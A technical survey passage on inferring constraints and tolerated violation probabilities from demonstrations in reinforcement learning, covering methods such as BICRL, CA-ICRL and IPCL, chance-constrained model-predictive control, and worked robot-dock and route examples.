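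This also fixes the maximum-transition estimator's sensitivity to a single mistake. One trip on Route A now multiplies the odds of "A excluded" against "no constraint" by 0.01 instead of zero. Each trip that avoids A multiplies them by 2.97, so five such trips outweigh one trip on A.

The observer has to choose η or infer it, and a high η can make a tolerance for risk look like carelessness. Suppose the demonstrator takes Route A on 10% of its trips. With η = 15%, the model attributes these trips to carelessness by a demonstrator that normally excludes A. Under Lu and Yi's definition, which applies δ to the whole policy, the same trips could be deliberate, because about 2.3% of all trips would end in a violation, which is within a limit of 5%.

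### Sampling constraint sets and penalties

A 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) possible sets of unsafe cells, too many for an observer to score them all. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) present Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), an algorithm that approximates the posterior by sampling. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each candidate consists of a 1 or 0 for every state, marking whether the state is constrained, and a penalty λ. The likelihood is the product of the demonstrator's action probabilities under the causal-entropy model.

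BICRL draws its samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the candidates that visits each one about as often as its posterior probability requires. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, spell out the steps of a similar sampler that works with features of states, such as "inside the red region":

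1. Pick a feature at random.
2. Propose a change to it, either by switching its constraint on or off or by adding Gaussian noise to its penalty.
3. Compute the likelihood of the data under the changed candidate.
4. Accept the change if the likelihood rises. If it falls, accept with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old.

In the three-route example, suppose the walk can only add or remove the exclusion of A. Given the demonstrated choices B, C, B, it always accepts a move from "no constraint" to "A excluded" and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.0054/0.1437, or 3.75%. In the long run it therefore spends 3.6% of its time at "no constraint", which is the posterior probability in the table above.

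The observer can report the most probable candidate or average over the samples. Averaging gives each state its own probability of being constrained, so it would show the two-thirds probabilities in the shortcut example. Liu and colleagues also say that BICRL uses the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. If each run used the same demonstrations, BICRL would count them repeatedly. A second pass over B, C, B would lower the probability of "no constraint" from 3.6% to 0.14% without any new evidence.

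According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even from unconnected state-action pairs, because the likelihood is a product over individual choices. It also handles suboptimal demonstrators and random environments, and an observer can use the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request. For larger problems, a hierarchical version infers constraints in separate parts of the environment and then combines them. They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods produced. Their tests measure how accurately the method locates constraints and how well a robot can use them, so they do not establish that it recovers a demonstrator's δ.

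### A penalty is not a violation limit

BICRL infers a penalty for violations rather than a limit on their probability. Liu and colleagues write the penalty as λ times the logarithm of an indicator that is 0 for forbidden actions. Taken literally, this formula makes the penalty infinite for every positive λ, so no demonstrations could determine λ. Papadimitriou and Brown use a finite version, in which the agent loses a fixed amount of reward each time it violates a constraint. They also interpret this amount as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight that a constrained optimizer gives to violations.

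A finite penalty lowers an action's value in proportion to its risk. If the penalty for a violation is 20 hours in the three-route example, Route A's value falls from −1 to −3 because of its 10% risk, and Route B's falls from −2 to −2.4. A chance constraint, by contrast, either rules out a route or leaves its value unchanged.

Suppose an observer fits a penalty to unlimited data from a demonstrator who actually follows a chance constraint with δ = 9%. The best-fitting penalty is about 43 hours per violation. The table compares the demonstrator with the fitted model under the original conditions and after the risk on Route A falls to 8%.

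| Risk on Route A | Rule | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Chance constraint, δ = 9% | never | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10% | Penalty of 43 hours | 4.4% | 51.1% | 44.5% |
| 8% | Chance constraint, δ = 9% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 8% | Penalty of 43 hours | 9.8% | 48.2% | 42.0% |

Even under the original conditions, the fitted penalty model gets the ratio of B to C wrong. The chance constraint leaves the ratio at 2.7 to 1, while a penalty large enough to discourage A also makes B less attractive. An observer with enough data could therefore detect that the penalty model is wrong. When the risk on A drops below δ, the demonstrator switches to A, and the penalty model badly underestimates the change. The observer would also have obtained the same 43 hours for any δ from 2% to just below 10%.

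Papadimitriou and Brown extend the penalty approach to constraints of different severity. They note that a self-driving car must avoid both pedestrians and tree branches, but with very different priorities. Their data are rankings instead of ordinary demonstrations: a person sorts trajectories into groups from best to worst, including some that violate constraints. The standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons uses only the order, so it represents a large difference between two groups poorly. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin m from the reward of the preferred trajectory:

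$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{R_i - m}}{e^{R_i - m} + e^{R_j}},$$

where R is the average reward per step, including penalties and scaled by the coefficient β. A larger m means that the rewards must differ more before the model predicts the preference with high probability. The person specifies how the gaps between groups compare, for example that the first gap is twice the second, and Papadimitriou and Brown tune the margins until the learned rewards reproduce that relation.

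One of their tests simulates a moving point that must reach a goal and avoid two regions. Entering one region lowers the reward by 10 units and entering the other lowers it by 100, and the trajectories are grouped as good, bad and very bad. They report that the method infers severity more accurately than earlier methods, though the person who sets the gaps directly provides part of that information.

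A penalty's severity affects how much risk an agent accepts, but it does not set a fixed limit. To gain 1 unit of reward, an optimal agent would accept up to a 10% risk of the 10-unit penalty or a 1% risk of the 100-unit penalty. To gain 2 units, it would accept up to 20% or 2%. A demonstrator with a chance constraint would keep the same limits for both rewards.

### Asking for a level of confidence

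An observer cannot switch constraints on and off one state at a time when states are continuous. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), which approximates the posterior without sampling whole sets of constraints. A neural network gives each state-action pair a Beta distribution over how permissible it is under the demonstrator's constraint.

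In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that methods of this kind then use the mean of the distribution, which does not guarantee that the inferred constraint is strict enough. Their method, CA-ICRL, lets a user specify a confidence level λ (not the same quantity as BICRL's penalty). CA-ICRL should then return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability at least λ.

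In the driving example, φ is the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution for φ, the same family used earlier for violation frequencies. The method then uses a cautious value φ*, chosen so that φ is at least φ* with probability λ.

For example, suppose the comparisons amount to nine demonstrations in favour of a trajectory and none against it, which gives a Beta(10, 1) distribution. At 90% confidence, φ* is 0.1^(1/10), or 79%. With 99 demonstrations in favour, φ* rises to 97.7%, so the constraint becomes looser as evidence accumulates. At 50% confidence, φ* is 93.3% with nine demonstrations.

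CA-ICRL alternates between updating the network and training a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The policy has to keep its expected cost, 1 − φ*, below a small budget. (The published algorithm puts the limit on φ* itself, which would require trajectories to look unsafe.)

The method also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, then collects more demonstrations and repeats the process if the policy earns less than the minimum. With few demonstrations, the inferred constraint is so strict that the policy earns little reward. This stopping rule is practical, but a low reward can also come from poor training or from a true constraint that makes the minimum impossible to reach.

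Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots with Gaussian noise in their motion. Each robot had to keep its horizontal position within a limit. The demonstrations were trajectories from policies trained with the true constraint, excluding any that violated it. At 70% confidence, the learned policies violated the true constraint in fewer than 30% of trajectories for four of the five robots. On the fifth, a pendulum, CA-ICRL and the four methods it was compared with all struggled. CA-ICRL generally violated the constraint less often and earned more reward than the other four methods. Two simulations built from recordings of motorway traffic, with a limit on speed or on the distance between cars, gave similar results.

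In another test with a walking robot, the confidence level was 80% and the number of demonstrations was 100, 200 or 300. The violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and more demonstrations led to higher rewards. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% lowered both the violation rate and the reward.

### 95% confidence and 5% tolerated risk

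Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as evidence that the method achieves 70% confidence, but this rate also depends on randomness in the environment. Liu and colleagues call uncertainty from limited data epistemic and uncertainty from random dynamics aleatoric.

On the loading dock, suppose the observer is 95% sure that the edge is at 10 m and gives the remaining 5% to an edge at 9.5 m. The robot aims at 9.67 m, with a stopping error of 0.2 m. If the edge is at 10 m, the robot rolls off about 5 times in 100 stops. If the edge is at 9.5 m, it rolls off about 80 times. The probability that it rolls off on the next stop combines both kinds of uncertainty:

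$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 80\% \approx 8.7\%.$$

More evidence for an edge at 10 m would lower this towards 5%, but not below it, because the stopping error would remain. The robot could instead aim at 9.53 m, which would lower its risk of crossing an edge at 10 m to 1%. The observer would still be 95% confident in the edge's position.

If a policy never breaks the inferred constraint, and that constraint is at least as strict as the true one in 70% of training runs, at most 30% of runs can produce violations. The average violation rate over equally long runs is then at most 30%. However, a low average violation rate does not show that the constraint was strict enough in most runs. Suppose 50 runs have an average violation rate of 20%. In 10 of them, the inferred constraint could have been too loose and the policy could have violated the true one on every trajectory, while the other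 40 (80%) inferred a strict enough constraint and had no violations. The average would also be 20% if all 50 runs inferred a constraint that was slightly too loose and each violated the true one on 20% of its trajectories.

An experimenter could test the confidence level directly by counting the runs in which the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times, which would be enough for a rough check. They did test calibration on 500 trajectories, half of them feasible, by comparing the predicted probability that a trajectory is feasible with how often that was true. CA-ICRL was better calibrated than VICRL for four of the five robots and about the same on the pendulum. This is closer to a test of confidence, but it averages over individual trajectories, so it does not show how often the whole constraint is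 strict enough.

CA-ICRL does not infer how much risk the demonstrator accepts. The user chooses the confidence level, the designer sets the cost budget, and the selected demonstrations contain no violations. A demonstrator with a δ of 1% and one with a δ of 20% could both supply such a dataset.

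## Simulations with a known answer: learned cost functions with a budget or a probability limit

The states of robots and cars vary continuously, so many methods learn a cost function instead of a list of forbidden cells. This function is usually a neural network that assigns a cost c(s, a) to each action a in each state s. The observer assumes that the demonstrator maximizes its reward while limiting C, the total cost of a trajectory. An expected-cost budget b requires E[C] ≤ b, and a chance constraint with cost threshold d requires P(C > d) ≤ δ.

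### From an average cost to a probability

The two constraints are the same if C is 1 for a trajectory that ever enters the unsafe set U and 0 otherwise. The average of C is then the violation probability, so a budget of 0.05 is a chance constraint with δ = 5%. To write C as a sum of per-step costs, the designer has to assign a cost of 1 to the first entry into U and 0 to every other step, so the state must record whether the trajectory has already entered U.

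If every step in U costs 1, the average of C is the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{unsafe steps} \mid \text{violation}].$$

The second factor is at least 1, so the expected count is at least the violation probability and can be much higher. In the earlier record of 100 trajectories, 5 entered U and stayed for 20 steps each, so the violation frequency is 5% and the average cost is 1. A demonstrator that spends exactly one step in U on every trajectory has the same average cost but a violation frequency of 100%.

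For other non-negative costs, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(C \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.$$

Suppose a robot uses 3 units of energy per trajectory on average. At most 30% of its trajectories can use 10 units or more, because a larger share would push the average above 3. The share is exactly 30% if those trajectories use 10 units each and the rest use none. If 1% use 300 units and the rest use none, the average is still 3, but the probability of using 10 or more is 1%. A limit on this probability does not limit the average, because a robot that stays below 10 units on 99% of its trajectories can use any amount of energy on the other 1%.

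### The scale of a learned budget

Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive factor k changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}[kC] \le kb \iff \mathbb{E}[C] \le b.$$

A cost of 1 for a violating trajectory with a budget of 0.05 allows exactly the same policies as a cost of 20 with a budget of 1, so no demonstrations could distinguish them. A learned budget can therefore be interpreted as a probability only if the observer fixes the cost at 1 for every violating trajectory and 0 for every other trajectory.

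In a chance constraint, the same rescaling changes c and d but not δ. Even so, δ is not identifiable, because an observer who is free to choose the cost function can also choose which trajectories count as violations.

### Learning a cost function under a fixed budget

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use the scaling argument to justify setting the budget in advance and learning only the cost function. They assume that the observer knows the reward. Their method alternates between two steps:

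1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose average cost under the current cost function is at most b, and add it to a list.
2. Change the cost function to make the policies on the list as expensive as possible, while keeping the average cost of the demonstrations at or below b.

In each round, the learned cost of some high-reward behaviour that the demonstrator avoided rises above the budget. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the method ends at the demonstrator's policy if both steps are solved exactly, there are finitely many policies, and no other policy earns the same reward as the demonstrator's.

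The learned constraint may differ from the demonstrator's. The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the demonstrator's cost equals the budget. The constraint is then to earn no more reward than the demonstrator did, which explains the behaviour without any reference to safety.

The second step is hard to solve exactly because it has to raise the cost of whichever policy on the list has the lowest cost. The practical version instead raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of the policies, so the guarantee no longer holds. It gives more weight to policies and trajectories that are unlike the demonstrations, since otherwise it would be raising and lowering the cost of the same behaviour at once.

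Fixing the budget is harmless only if the cost can take any value. The network in these experiments outputs costs between 0 and 1, so it cannot always scale them up to match a larger budget. For example, on a grid where a trajectory lasts at most 50 steps, the total cost cannot exceed 50, so a budget above 50 would not rule out any trajectory. When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget on two grids from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, the method assigned high costs to more cells and its error increased.

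### What the budgets allowed

The tests cover two 7-by-7 grids, two versions of CartPole (a cart that must balance a pole) and two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The demonstrations come from policies trained with the true cost. The table gives the mean squared difference between the true and the learned cost, averaged over five training runs. A network that output 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 0.25 if the true costs were all 0 or 1. GAIL-Constraint adapts a method for imitating demonstrations, and ICRL learns hard constraints.

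| Environment | Budget | Gaurav and colleagues | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Grid B | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CartPole, keep right | 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| CartPole, stay near the middle | 30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Ant | 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| HalfCheetah | 15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The method located the costly states more accurately than the other two in every case. Gaurav and colleagues picked the budgets by trying 30 and 50 for CartPole and 5 and 15 for the robots, so the method did not have to find them.

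None of these budgets is a violation probability. Gaurav and colleagues chose 0.99 on the grids to rule out any cell with a cost of 1, but the budget applies to the average across trajectories, so a policy could cross one such cell on 99% of them and still comply. In CartPole, future costs count for 1% less with each step, so a budget of 50 lets the cart spend its first 68 steps in the costly region on every trajectory. The budget is deliberately this loose because the cart may start in that region and needs time to leave.

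On Grid A, the error in the learned cost function fell from 0.08 without random slips to 0.02 with a 10% chance of slipping, then rose to 0.03 at 30% and 0.08 at 50%. Gaurav and colleagues explain that a few slips take the agent to more states, which gives the algorithm more states to avoid, while many slips make the demonstrations too noisy. The scores measure only this error, not whether the method could distinguish a violation caused by a slip from one the demonstrator had accepted.

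Two further tests use recordings of real traffic, for which nobody knows the true constraint. From about 100 trajectories in HighD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, the method inferred that a car should keep 60–80 m behind the one in front at 72 km/h and 125–150 m at 144 km/h. Both correspond to roughly 3–4 seconds, measured between the centres of the cars. The budget was again set in advance, at 0.1, so the result describes a distance these drivers usually kept, not the collision risk they accepted.

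The other test uses about 1,000 lane changes from a similar dataset, ExiD. The learned cost discourages moving away from the target lane, especially when the car is far from it. This is plausible, but the experimenters selected trajectories with completed lane changes, and that selection could produce the same pattern without any constraint.

### Replacing the budget with a probability limit

Gaurav and colleagues suggest a probability limit as future work, and Gaurav's doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (2025), develops it. The thesis uses the chance constraint above, P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, but Gaurav writes δ for the probability of satisfying the constraint, so his 0.7 is a tolerated violation probability of 30%. The probability covers randomness in both the policy and the environment, as in Lu and Yi's definition.

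The thesis tries two approaches. The indirect one reuses the earlier method with a smaller budget. By Markov's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d\,\delta \;\Longrightarrow\; P(C \le d) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With d = 0.99 and δ = 40%, for example, the budget is 0.396. Keeping the average cost within this budget guarantees the chance constraint but can be stricter than necessary. On one grid the starting area overlaps the unsafe cells, so some violations are unavoidable. If 30% of trajectories start in an unsafe cell and need two steps to leave, the average cost is 0.6, which exceeds the budget even though the 30% violation frequency is within the 40% limit. Recovering the constraint with the indirect approach was difficult on this grid.

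The direct approach, inverse probabilistic constraint learning (IPCL), keeps the two alternating steps but replaces average costs with violation probabilities. The first step finds the best policy whose violation probability is at most δ. The second chooses the constraint so that the earlier policies violate it as often as possible, while the demonstrator's violation probability is at most δ.

A trajectory either violates the constraint or does not, and a small change to the network usually leaves that count unchanged. Training by small improvements therefore has nothing to follow. IPCL replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of the total cost:

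$$h(C) = \frac12 - \frac12 \cdot \frac{C-d}{\sqrt{(C-d)^2+\epsilon}},$$

where ε is a small positive number. The function is close to 1 for costs well below d and close to 0 for costs well above it. A trajectory that exceeds the threshold by √ε counts as about 15% compliant. Gaurav prefers this function to the more common logistic curve because its slope fades more slowly away from the threshold, so trajectories far from it still affect the training.

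Gaurav also gives a convergence proof for IPCL, but it has a gap. The proof compares the learned cost with a constant cost that puts every trajectory over the threshold, but the second step rules out any cost that puts the demonstrator's trajectories over it. Using the true cost in the comparison seems to close the gap, provided the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one and the initial cost function does not exclude it.

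### The probability limit is supplied

In the simulated tests, Gaurav gave both approaches the threshold d and the δ he had used to generate the demonstrations. The violation rates in the table are averages over five runs.

| Environment | d | δ | Error, indirect | Error, IPCL | Violation rate, indirect | Violation rate, IPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.99 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 14% | 28% |
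| CartPole | 20 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5% | 29% |
| Ant | 15 | 30% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 15% | 28% |
| HalfCheetah | 15 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 28% | 39% |

IPCL had the lower error in three of the four environments, though on the grid the difference was only 0.01. The indirect approach was more cautious in all four, as expected from Markov's inequality. Outside the grid, the two approaches used different algorithms to train their policies, which may account for some of the difference in results.

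A third method, an uncertainty-aware version of ICRL, had the highest error in every environment and violated its constraint on every trajectory in three of them. Gaurav notes that the method's designers intended it for a limit on the conditional value-at-risk, so it may have been at a disadvantage.

The violation rates are weak evidence of the demonstrator's tolerance. According to Gaurav, they refer to the constraint that each method learned, so a rate close to δ shows that policy training met the limit it was given. The averages also obscure failures in individual runs. On CartPole, IPCL's policies complied on an average of 71% of trajectories, just above the required 70%, but the standard deviation between runs was 11 percentage points, so at least one of the five runs must have fallen below 70%.

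Another test ran IPCL on a single set of CartPole demonstrations with three different limits, equivalent to δ = 50%, 30% and 10%. IPCL returned a different cost function for each limit, and each learned policy visited states similar to the demonstrator's. Gaurav accepts all three as valid alternative constraints. The demonstrations were therefore compatible with tolerances as different as 10% and 50%.

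This is the same ambiguity as in the loading dock example with an unknown edge, where each supplied δ gives a different edge position that fits the same data perfectly.

The HighD recordings gave a similar result. The learned costly region did not overlap the drivers' recorded speeds and gaps with δ = 10%, but it did with δ = 50%. The supplied limit therefore determined how much of the drivers' ordinary behaviour counted as a violation. In the thesis, Gaurav lists the need to set this limit in advance as a limitation of the method.

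An observer who already knows the unsafe set could infer δ instead of the cost function. With the cost fixed at 0 or 1, the observer could run only the first step of the procedure for several values of δ and keep those whose policies match the demonstrations. Where the constraint binds, this would identify δ, because the cost function could no longer adapt to the chosen value.

### Soft penalties and resemblance to the demonstrations

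Other methods allow occasional violations without setting a budget or a limit. *Making human-like trade-offs in constrained environments by learning from demonstrations* (Glazier and colleagues, 2021) learns a penalty and adds it to the known reward. As Gaurav and colleagues describe the method, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so penalized trajectories become rarer but are not excluded. The learned constraints should hold with high probability in the demonstrations.

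Like BICRL's penalty, this one does not set a fixed limit on the probability of a violation. In this model, a penalty of 2 on violating trajectories divides the odds of a violation by e², or about 7.4. This lowers the share of trajectories that violate from 7.1% to 1.0%, or from 50% to 11.9%, depending on the share without the penalty.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Baert and colleagues (2023), also learns a cost function, but uses McPherson and colleagues' causal-entropy model, which is better suited to random environments. It does not turn the learned cost into a probability limit.

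Some methods learn a number between 0 and 1 for each step that is easy to mistake for a probability of safety. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* discusses one such method, in which a network estimates φ(s, a), the probability that a step belongs to the distribution of demonstrated steps. The cost of a trajectory is 1 minus the product of φ over all its steps. With φ = 0.99 at each of 50 steps, the cost is 39.5%, and a single step unlike the demonstrations can bring it close to 100%. The paper criticizes this cost as too strict.

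In a random environment, a slip can take a robot to a harmless state that is absent from the demonstrations, so a low φ does not necessarily mean a high risk. The paper's algorithm, SafeQIL, learns action values that favour returning from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. It also estimates safety from resemblance to the demonstrations and is not designed to recover the constraint or its limit.

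### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with a hard constraint and a perfect learner, the learned region may differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. For a car driving through a forest, the failure set is the space occupied by the trees. A car speeding towards a tree a metre away is outside the failure set but inside the tube.

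A demonstrator who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, because entering it leads to a crash. The optimal policies are therefore the same whether the constraint forbids only the trees or the whole tube, so a learner cannot use safe demonstrations to distinguish the two constraints. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the learner recovers the tube. Their demonstrator maximizes reward plus causal entropy, so its choices are as varied as the constraint and the reward allow. The learner starts with an unconstrained policy and trains an ideal classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the demonstrator visits. The classifier marks exactly the states in the tube as forbidden.

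Unlike the failure set, the tube depends on the dynamics. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry track needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, so at that speed any position within 10 m of a tree straight ahead belongs to the tube. On a wet track where it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 m. An observer who learned the constraint on the dry track would mark 15 m as safe, although a car on the wet track could not stop in that distance.

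Their theorem covers hard constraints. What follows is an inference about chance constraints, not part of their result. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s. In a deterministic world, m(s) is 1 inside the tube and 0 outside it, but with random dynamics it can take any value in between. A demonstrator with a limit δ on the whole trajectory must satisfy

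$$P(\text{visit } s) \times m(s) \le \delta$$

for every state s. With δ = 5%, it can visit a state with m(s) = 50% on up to 10% of its trajectories, and a state where failure is certain on up to 5%. The demonstrations may therefore include states inside the tube. A classifier that looks for states the demonstrator never visits could miss them, so the observer would have to compare how often each state appears.

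If the demonstrator instead applies its limit again in every state, it will avoid moving into states where m(s) > δ. The set of these states is the natural analogue of the tube, and it depends on both δ and the dynamics. Suppose the car's stopping distance from 10 m/s is Gaussian, with a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. At that speed, a driver with δ = 5% will keep at least 11.6 m from the tree, and one with δ = 1% will keep at least 12.3 m from it.

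A robot that mistakes the learned boundary for the tree itself will add a safety margin to the one the boundary already includes. If it copies the driver with δ = 5% and treats 11.6 m as the distance at which a stop barely succeeds, adding a margin for 5% risk increases that distance to 13.3 m. Its actual risk of hitting the tree is then about 0.05%, a hundredth of what the driver accepted.

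## Simulated robots: motion planning and model-predictive control with inferred constraints

Once an observer has estimated a boundary and a tolerated violation probability δ, a robot can plan with them. A common method is chance-constrained model-predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly computes a short-horizon plan under a chance constraint and carries out only the first step of each plan.

### One cycle of chance-constrained MPC

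Suppose the dock robot approaches the edge in several moves instead of one. It stands 8 m from the back wall, can move up to 0.5 m per step, and wants to be at 9.9 m. Each move has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The robot plans four steps ahead, with δ = 5% at each planned step. One cycle has five parts:

1. Predict the distribution of future positions. The errors accumulate, so the standard deviation k steps ahead is 0.1√k m.
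2. Subtract the safety margin κσ from the edge at each step, with κ = 1.64 as in the single-stop case.
3. Find the moves that bring the robot closest to its target while each predicted mean position stays within its tightened limit.
4. Carry out the first move.
5. Measure the new position and start again.

| Steps ahead | Standard deviation | Margin | Tightened limit | Planned position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
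| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.16 m | 9.84 m | 8.50 m |
| 2 | 0.14 m | 0.23 m | 9.77 m | 9.00 m |
| 3 | 0.17 m | 0.28 m | 9.72 m | 9.50 m |
| 4 | 0.20 m | 0.33 m | 9.67 m | 9.67 m |

The first move might leave the robot at 8.56 m instead of 8.50 m. The robot then discards the other three moves and plans again. The moment that was four steps away is now three steps away, so its limit rises from 9.67 m to 9.72 m. By the time that moment is one step away, its limit is 9.84 m, and the robot will aim there rather than at 9.67 m.

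An observer therefore has to know how often the robot replans. Someone who saw it aim at 9.84 m but used the four-step standard deviation of 0.2 m would infer a δ of 21% instead of 5%.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

In the three-route example, the maximum-transition estimator returned 2% for a demonstrator whose δ was 5%. A planner that used this estimate would keep a margin of 2.05σ instead of 1.64σ, about 25% wider. For a single stop on the dock with σ = 0.2 m, the robot would stop 8 cm further from the edge than necessary. Estimating 5% when δ is 2% would make the margin 20% narrower and the risk 2.5 times what the demonstrator accepts.

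An extra eight centimetres of clearance may make little difference on an open dock, but it can close off a narrow route. If the robot has to drive between two drops 0.75 m apart, a 5% limit on each side requires 0.66 m, so the robot can pass. A 2% limit requires 0.82 m, so the planner would find no path.

Errors in δ and in the boundary can also cancel out under the original conditions but stop cancelling when the conditions change. In the earlier dock example, a planner that used the mistaken edge at 9.8 m and a δ of 26% would aim correctly on the dry floor but run a 12.5% risk on the wet one.

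Some planners learn the margin directly instead of using δ. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cho and Oh, 2018) describes an early example. Traffic rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time, which scores how well a trajectory satisfies each rule. For lane keeping, the score is the distance to the nearer lane border, and it becomes negative when the car crosses that border.

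For each situation in the expert's driving, the method records the lowest score over the next few steps. It predicts this value for new situations with Gaussian-process regression, which also gives each prediction a standard deviation that is larger far from the data. The MPC controller must keep each rule's score above the predicted value. For example, a value of −1 m for the centre line lets the car cross it by up to a metre to pass an obstacle. If the prediction is too uncertain, the controller uses zero instead, so the car must obey the rule.

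The learned value describes how far the expert departs from a rule, not how often. A value of −1 m permits a crossing every time the situation arises. A positive value is more like the margin κσ. If the noise level were among its inputs, the regression could learn that this margin doubles on a wet floor. But it would predict only the product κσ, so an observer would still have to divide by σ to find δ.

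### The risk of a plan and the risk of a run

The 5% limit in the MPC example applies to each planned step. If the robot works near the edge for 20 steps and aims at 9.84 m each time, it has a 64% chance of rolling off at some point.

A joint limit on each plan does not determine the risk of the run either. Suppose the robot may have at most a 5% chance of rolling off at any point in its four-step plan. The total risk over 20 steps depends on where the planner puts the risk within each plan:

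- If it always puts the whole 5% on the first step, the risk of the run is again 64%.
- If it gives each step 1.25%, the risk of the run is 22%.
- If it always leaves the risk to the last step, the robot replans before it gets there, and the risk of the run is close to zero.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) say in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that this replanning makes the actual violation probability under MPC hard to assess. An observer who measured violations over whole runs could not infer the limit on each plan's violation probability without knowing how the planner allocates risk.

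Cordiano and colleagues instead extend the limit on the whole trajectory to an unlimited time. A robot with the same positive risk at every step would be certain to violate this constraint eventually, so the risk must fade quickly enough. For example, if the probability that the first violation happens at step 1 is 2.5%, and this probability halves with each later step, the total is 5%. Cordiano and colleagues show that the constraint can be satisfied even with unbounded noise when the controller drives the state towards a point inside the safe set and the mean squared distance to that point shrinks geometrically. The total risk then has a finite bound, which is below δ if the system starts close enough to the point.

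### Policies with memory or random choices

Under a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation during a run, the best action may depend on more than the current state. Suppose a robot may touch a lawn on at most 5% of its runs. Once it has slipped onto the grass, the run counts as a violation whatever happens next. The robot can then cross the rest of the lawn if that is quicker, although it would avoid the same grass in a run without a slip.

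Cordiano and colleagues handle this by adding a flag ξ to the state. It is 1 as long as the run has had no violation and 0 afterwards. A second variable, ψ, is 1 only at the step of the first violation:

$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t \,\mathbf{1}[x_{t+1} \notin U], \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \xi_t - \xi_{t+1}.$$

The variable ψ serves as the first-entry cost described for the cost-function methods, so the limit on the joint violation probability becomes a limit on the expected total of ψ, without Boole's inequality.

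Their algorithm then assigns a penalty to the first violation and adjusts it until the robot complies with the limit. For a given penalty, the robot minimizes its ordinary objective plus the penalty times the violation probability. A third added variable tracks time, because the ordinary objective is discounted over time and violations are not.

This difference can make the robot treat the same risk differently at different times. For example, suppose a shortcut saves an hour and carries a 2% risk of a violation, a violation counts as a loss of 25 hours, and savings lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. The expected loss from a violation is always 0.5 hours. The saving is worth 0.53 hours at step 6 and 0.48 hours at step 7, so the robot takes the shortcut up to step 6 but not later.

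The best policy may also be random. In the three-route example, the best policy under a 5% limit on the whole policy is a mixture of Routes A and B that reaches the limit, and no single route satisfies the limit and does as well. Cordiano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and feasible once the state includes the added variables. The three-route example shows that this result cannot hold for every problem.

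An observer who assumes a simpler policy can therefore misread such a demonstrator. If the observer ignores the flag, the deliberate moves across the lawn after a slip suggest that the lawn is not forbidden, and the maximum-transition estimator would set the limit for those cells close to 100%. If the observer ignores time, the refusals after step 6 look like random choices. If the observer applies the limit to each action, a random mixture of routes makes δ look too high.

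The observer can avoid the first two errors by adding the same variables to its model of the demonstrator. However, the flag depends on which states are unsafe, so an observer still searching for the unsafe set has to recompute both the flag and the demonstrator's policy for every candidate set.

### Planning with a belief over constraints

A planner must also account for the observer's uncertainty about the boundary. The safest response is to satisfy every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, but in a cluttered room this may leave no path. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) instead limits the probability that a plan violates the true constraint, given what the observer knows.

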